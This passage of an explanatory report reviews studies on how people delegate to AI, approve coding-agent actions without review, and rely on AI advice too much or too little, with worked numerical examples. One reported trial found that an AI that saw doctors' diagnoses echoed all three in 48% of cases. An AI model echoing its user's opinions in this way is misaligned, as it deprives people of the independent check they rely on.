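Delegation can also make dishonesty easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people watch ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to instruct a machine to report for them. About 75% were honest when they wrote a rule for each number, about 50% when they chose the machine's training data, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

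Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, without having to state the lie explicitly as they would when writing the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6".

In surveys, people most often demand accuracy from AI, yet about 85% of the people given the dial turned it away from accuracy. They may still have trusted the machine in Lee and See's sense, since they expected it to help them achieve their goals. This kind of trust is not evidence that an AI treats anyone else well.

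The experiments don't show that people delegate in order to cheat. In a version where 596 people could choose whether to delegate, about half did so, regardless of how they had to instruct the machine. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the lie was easier to deny. In later experiments, participants tried the task both by themselves and by delegating it, and 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future.

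### Worried users who approve anyway

Software developers provide better evidence that people delegate to AI they don't much trust. Many use AI coding agents, which write code, run commands and change files, and can ask the developer for permission before they act. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of these, 68% were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets such as passwords, and 62% about unsafe commands, but 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

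Developers who knew about problems with agents tended to review their actions less closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent the whole profession.

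Convenience probably explains much of this. The most common reasons for using agents were finishing faster (80%) and avoiding tedious work (64%). Reading every request uses up some of the time saved.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show a similar habit. They approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. But people who reject so many plans don't seem to trust the agent completely, and they may be approving single actions because they are tired of being asked. Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

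A default setting can also lead people to delegate without trust. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. Someone who never opens the settings may therefore delegate more than before without trusting the agent more. Employers can set this default for their staff, as the company Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees.

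### Keeping a decision the AI would make better

Other people decide for themselves even when they have good reason to expect the AI to do better. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did.

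Participants were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, so distrust of AI was probably not the main obstacle to delegation. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people like to make their own decisions. But participants may also have doubted the performance figures or, like the overconfident managers in the hiring experiments by Dargnies and colleagues, thought they could beat them.

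Researchers can measure the wish for control in money by paying people to give it up, as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf did in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*. Suppose the café owner expects to gain $5 by delegating an invoice but will do so only if someone pays her at least another $8. Deciding for herself is then worth 5 + 8 = $13 to her. If she underestimates the AI's accuracy, though, part of that $13 comes from her mistake and not from a wish for control. The researchers therefore compared people who had information about the algorithm's performance with people who had none. The information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm, at least at some of the prices.

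Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, measured how much people value choosing for themselves, apart from any benefit the choice brings. Most participants valued making the choice themselves, but a substantial minority preferred not to choose. Two people who agree about an AI's accuracy could therefore differ on whether to let it decide.

Professionals may also hold back because they expect to be blamed. Irlenbusch lists "defensive rejection" of AI alongside blame shifting as an accountability problem. In the manager's formula, fear of blame can also lead him to keep a decision. Suppose the AI is now right 85% of the time, so delegating would gain $60 before counting blame. If being blamed costs him $100 for his own errors but $700 for the AI's, the blame terms come to 100 × 0.20 − 700 × 0.15 = −$85. This outweighs the $60 gain, so he will keep the decision and the café will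 lose the benefit of the better AI.

Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would accept less autonomy from AI in work where they were responsible for the outcome. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, however, developers of safety-critical systems approved most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Responsibility may affect what people say they would accept more than what they do in practice.

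Trust also has less effect on some kinds of access. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57% said they were more likely to give an agent permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, but 62% said they would never give one access to sensitive data. People may not act as they answer in a survey, however, and 21% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

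### When is it reasonable to keep control?

Whether enjoying a decision is a good reason not to delegate it to an AI depends partly on who bears the consequences. A café owner who gives up $13 to handle an invoice herself is spending her own money on something she values. A doctor who keeps a diagnosis that an AI would make more reliably puts the patient's health at risk, so the doctor's enjoyment is a poor reason. It would be different if the patient wanted the doctor to decide, as many do.

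If the doctor keeps the decision for fear of blame, the hospital could change who is held responsible for the AI's errors. Giving the doctor a better accuracy figure might do little.

People may also do a task themselves to learn from it. About half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The delegation rule covers only the current decision, so it leaves out the value of getting better at later ones.

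A person can also hand over the work and keep only the final approval. Let e be the chance that the AI makes an error, d the chance that the person would catch it, L the cost of the error and k the cost of checking. The check is worth making when

e × d × L > k.

Suppose the assistant gets 5% of payments wrong, and a quick check takes $2 worth of the café owner's time and catches half of the errors. If a wrong payment costs her $1,000 because she can't get the money back, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $25 on average, well over the $2 it takes. If she can cancel a wrong payment for $20, a check saves only 50 cents. She can therefore reasonably insist on approving irreversible payments by an assistant she trusts, while letting one she trusts less make reversible payments without approval.

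### What students wanted from an agent

Students in a small experiment made a similar distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
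|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email but only identified the file, though submitting the wrong file could have done more damage than a clumsy email. All 20 students commented that it had sent the email without asking for confirmation, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when a person is unhappy that the agent acted without permission even though it did the job well. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review.

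The email task also had the lowest success rating, so lower quality may explain part of the fall in trust. Quality is less likely to explain the wish for approval, which was 1.8 points higher than for any other task, while trust was only 0.7 points lower. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of another person seeing it.

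Eighteen of the students thought the agent was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none was completely unwilling to use it.

Developers seem to vary their demands less by task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2%. Most of the variation came from neither source. The small difference between activities doesn't necessarily contradict the student results, because one activity can include both harmless and irreversible actions.

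When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for firm limits on agents, or for actions that people can see or undo. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people act when their trust outweighs the risk they perceive. An undo button can therefore increase delegation by reducing that risk, even if trust stays the same.

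### What changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they use them more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The data come from before auto mode became the default.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks the experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It also thinks the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests growing trust.

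The rise could have other causes. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners use automatic approval, and 50 of the 80 cautious ones later give up on the agent. The share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), although nobody has changed their habits. Users also had to turn automatic approval on, so some may simply have discovered the setting.

People who give an agent a job with hundreds of steps may stop approving each one because it takes too long, whether or not they trust the agent. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

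### Executives and their firms

*Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 5,002 American office workers who use AI, run by Charter, a workplace research and media company. About 33% of the 503 executives said they trust AI more than their own judgment, as did 35% of managers and 16% of workers without management duties. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, thinks pressure to produce answers quickly is part of the reason. If so, deadlines may encourage people to rely on AI, but the survey didn't test this. It also didn't measure whether respondents follow AI's advice.

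Many large firms still don't let AI act. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports PYMNTS's own May survey of 60 technology executives at American firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. All the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms let agents look things up but not act, and no firm fully allowed autonomous action, though these firms used AI widely for jobs such as drafting contracts. The sample is small, and software companies may be less cautious.

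Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat about letting AI agents change live software without human review if the changes pass automated tests. In August, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation allowed some such changes or was working towards allowing them within a year, down from 75% in July. Only 32% said their organisation already allowed them, and only for low-risk agents or changes.

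The fall may not be a real trend. VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, all self-selected readers or panel members, and August's 140 respondents included more people with the final say on buying AI. But the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Firms had some reason for caution. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said a system had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw.

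### Which comes first?

Trust is one cause of delegation, and the experiments on stated accuracy are the best evidence for this. But the worried developers delegated despite serious doubts, so a high level of trust isn't necessary. People may still need to expect that the AI will probably do the job and that any damage will be bearable.

Delegating to an AI can also lead people to trust it, and surveys taken at a single point in time can't rule this out. Some people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became more willing to give permissions as they gained experience with particular agents.

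Researchers could separate the effect of trust on delegation from the effect of delegation on trust by measuring people's trust, giving a random half of them an agent that acts without asking, and measuring everyone's trust again a month later. Anthropic's change of default came close to this experiment, because many users started delegating more without having decided to. But the company changed the default for whole groups of customers at once, and those who kept the old one were mostly large organisations and programmers using other versions of the service, who may trust AI more or less than the others.

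## Do people rely on AI too much or too little, and what corrects it?

People rely on AI both too much and too little. In several recent experiments, the same people followed much of an AI's wrong advice and rejected some of its right advice. Which mistake does more harm depends largely on whether the AI is better at the task than they are. Some remedies have improved decisions by several percentage points, but they can fail when the AI is confident and wrong.

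### Counting both mistakes

Researchers can measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that people reject. Suppose the café owner reviews 100 of her assistant's recommendations, and 80 are right.

| | She follows it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right (80) | 76 | 4 |
| Assistant is wrong (20) | 15 | 5 |

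Her under-reliance is 4/80, or 5%, and her over-reliance is 15/20, or 75%.

She agreed with the assistant 91 times out of 100, but we can tell little from that figure alone about how well she did. An invoice has only two possible answers, pay or query, so she is right whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation. She followed 76 right recommendations and rejected 5 wrong ones, so she got 81 invoices right. Someone else who agreed 91 times could have got as many as 89 right, by following all 80 right recommendations and 11 wrong ones, or as few as 71, by following 71 right recommendations and all 20 wrong ones.

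A high rate of over-reliance isn't always a mistake, either. Suppose the owner has no idea which recommendations are wrong and rejects a share r of them at random. The share of invoices she gets right is

0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r = 0.8 − 0.6r.

Rejecting one recommendation in ten costs her six percentage points. Her best policy is to reject none, although her over-reliance will then be 100%.

The same can be true if she has an opinion about each invoice. Say she is right 70% of the time, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 38 invoices in 100, and the assistant will be right on 24 of those. She should accept the assistant's answer every time, unless she can tell from an invoice that it is one of the other 14. If she were the more accurate of the two, she should keep her own answer every time.

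### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

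Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on those cases. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

However, the trial had no group working without AI. The doctors who received three wrong recommendations also did not get three right ones, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the lack of good advice. The researchers also chose how many errors to plant, so the result shows how doctors respond to wrong advice but not how often they would get it.

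Experience gives some protection against relying on AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

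Some apparent over-reliance on AI is people making the same mistake on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some consultations. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for only about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

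The AI also did more good than harm in that study. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's benefit, because the doctors working without it could not look anything up. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI.

People may also follow advice that they already suspect is wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to accept or reject 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. Yet they trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.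 (The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rates may be slightly higher.)

Even this half-hearted checking helped, because the AI was wrong so often. Participants made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything and 52% if they had rejected everything.

Less evidence comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

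### Why wrong answers are hard to spot

A chatbot can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 Americans a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When the exam answers came with the models' ordinary explanations, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

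The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half of the exam questions right. People used to chatbots doing better than that would have guessed too high.

That objection doesn't apply to another of their findings, that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, participants would rate the right one as more likely to be correct only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

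Participants also answered the exam questions after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they would have done slightly better by always following the model, even though it was often wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all far weaker than current models. People would overestimate a better model's accuracy less often, since there is less room to overestimate a system that is nearly always right, but its remaining errors wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

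### Rejecting an AI that is right

People can also be too sceptical, especially when agreeing with the AI means accusing someone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. The researchers showed them made-up verdicts presented as the output of an AI lie detector. These verdicts were 89% accurate for one group and 54% for the other. Both the verdicts and the participants' answers used a 100-point scale from certain lie to certain truth.

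In the 89% group, when the AI judged an account to be a lie, participants' answers were on average 17 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the AI's. When the AI judged an account to be true, their answers were only about 3 points closer to the lying end. The more confident the AI was that someone was lying, the further participants moved from its verdict.

The scale itself could produce some of that pattern, because cautious answers near the middle are further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But the disagreement didn't grow in the same way when the AI was confident that an account was true, so the accusation seems to have mattered too.

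This scepticism made people's judgements worse. Given one true account and one false one, the 89% accurate AI would rate the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, but participants who saw its verdicts would do so only 76% of the time. In the 54% group, participants did about as badly as the AI.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to detect lies, assume by default that others are honest, and worry about the consequences of calling someone a liar. In real life, that worry can be reasonable, since a false accusation may do more harm than an undetected lie. But caution alone can't explain the result. Someone who only required stronger evidence before calling anyone a liar would still rank the accounts in the same order as the AI, and the 76% and 90% depend only on that order.

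Doctors also miss out on good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Some doctors probably rejected good answers, but others may have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers.

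### Does a person with an AI beat the better of the two?

People who make the final decision would score the same as the AI if they always followed it. A group that scores lower must have rejected more of the AI's right answers than it corrected wrong ones. Such a group would have done better by relying on the AI more, even if it followed many wrong answers.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary between people. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

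Much depended on which of the two was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Two tasks in an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
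| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In the hotel task, people improved a lot with the AI's help, but for every 100 reviews they wrongly overruled the AI four more times than they corrected it.

Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same team published a follow-up that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*). It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers and will update automatically as new studies appear. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is too uncertain to show that the shortfall has grown since the earlier analysis,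 but there is no sign that it has shrunk.

It also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments measured the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

In the new analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The café owner could divide the work this way by handing over only the printed invoices, so that she no longer has to judge the assistant's answers one at a time. The evidence for dividing work is only suggestive, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways too.

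### Showing how sure the AI is

Many studies judge a remedy by whether it raises trust. But as Visser and colleagues point out, more trust can correct only under-reliance. To avoid over-reliance, people need to recognise the cases in which they shouldn't follow the AI.

A confidence score for each answer could help with that. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of the 60 invoices with high scores and 57.5% of the 40 with low scores. It gets 57 + 23 = 80 out of 100 right. If the café owner is right 70% of the time on both kinds, she should follow the assistant on the first 60 and use her own judgement on the other 40. Together they would get 57 + 28 = 85 right, more than either would alone.

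In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. They asked 272 Americans to predict whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right in 80% of the cases. Some saw its confidence in each prediction, while others saw how accurate it was for people similar to the one they were judging.

| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
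|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group with no AI, with between one and two more correct predictions out of 40. Both also scored slightly higher than the AI.

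Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the scores were high for half of the AI's errors and low for the rest. Compared with people who saw only the AI's predictions, people who saw either kind of score followed it more often on the high-score errors and less often on the low-score ones. A confidence score can therefore shift over-reliance to cases where the AI is wrong but its score is high.

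Confidence scores don't reliably help, even when they carry useful information. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that results were no better on average in experiments that showed people the AI's confidence than in those that didn't. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model writing "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. People became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, so a user who doubts the AI's answer may need another source, such as a specialist or a reference book.

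### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. In the apartment experiments, too, estimating the price first removed the harm of seeing the model's formula.

A trial with 70 American doctors suggests that having doctors answer before the AI matters less when the AI is very good. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, some doctors saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. In both cases, the AI then compared the two sets of ideas and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference materials, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone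 scored 87%.

The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether answering first would have protected doctors from bad advice.

Among the doctors who answered first, scores on those decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after they saw the AI's answer. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was significant only when the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

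The trial exposed another problem with having doctors answer first. They typed their diagnoses into the system before the AI gave its supposedly independent opinion, and the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases the researchers checked. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases.

An AI that repeats the doctor's opinion is less useful as a check on it. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and an independent AI would give a different answer in 18 of them. If seeing the doctor's answer leads the AI to agree with ten of the mistakes, its disagreement will alert the doctor to only the other ten. The remedy is to give the AI the patient's details but not the doctor's opinion.

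People who have already committed to an answer may also respond poorly to good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed more with the planted errors than with the AI's correct ratings, so they noticed many of the errors. But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%), though some of their ratings needed no revision.

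### Warnings

A general warning takes almost no effort to give, and it sometimes works. In the tissue-sample experiment, it worked for the students who had read an error rate for the AI.

A more detailed warning had a weaker effect in a study by Ventura and colleagues. They showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions and warned some of them that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. The warning affected how closely people's ratings of single assessments matched the AI's performance, but had no reliable effect on how closely their overall trust in the system matched it. The match also did not improve as people saw more cases. The study measured ratings, not decisions, so it is unclear whether the warning would improve people's decisions.

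The best result for a warning comes from a trial that also told doctors which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a red, amber or green light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

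The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the accuracy figure and how much from the lights, though stated accuracy alone did little in the income experiment. The lights may also work less well outside the trial. Other models are likely to detect an error planted by a researcher because they would not have made it, but they may miss a natural error if they were trained on similar data and make the same mistake. A hospital would also have to pay for three extra assessments of every recommendation and keep checking that a green light was justified.

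People may use all of these remedies better if they find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative signs that human–AI combinations did better when participants got this feedback.

### When the AI is nearly always right

As AI improves, checking its answers can start to do more harm than good. Suppose the café owner corrects half of the assistant's wrong recommendations but also rejects one in ten of the right ones. If the assistant is right on 80 of 100 invoices, she corrects ten errors and spoils eight right answers, leaving 82 right. If a newer assistant is right on 98, she corrects one error and spoils about ten right answers, leaving about 89 right. With the same skill as before, she now makes the result about nine points worse than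 if she had accepted every recommendation.

She may also spot a smaller share of the errors once they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed a larger share of their targets when there were fewer to find. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. Taking the majority view of several people then led to even more misses. If three people each independently miss 60% of errors, the majority will miss about 65%.

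A good AI can also make people careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Once a model stops making blatant mistakes, the errors that remain may also be harder to notice. The experts in *EduPanel* noticed 55% of planted four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

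None of this makes a less accurate AI safer. In the example at the start of this section, the owner followed 15 of the assistant's 20 errors. If the assistant made only two errors in 100 and she followed both, her over-reliance would be 100%, but she would follow far fewer errors. She would be worse off only if each of those errors did much more harm.

She does need to change what she checks. In the earlier example of payments she couldn't reverse, a $2 check of a $1,000 payment saved $25 when the assistant got 5% of payments wrong. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the check saves $2.50. If she also becomes half as good at spotting errors because they are rare, it saves $1.25, less than the $2 it costs. On a $10,000 payment, the check would still save $12.50. She should therefore stop checking the small payments and spend the time on the large ones.
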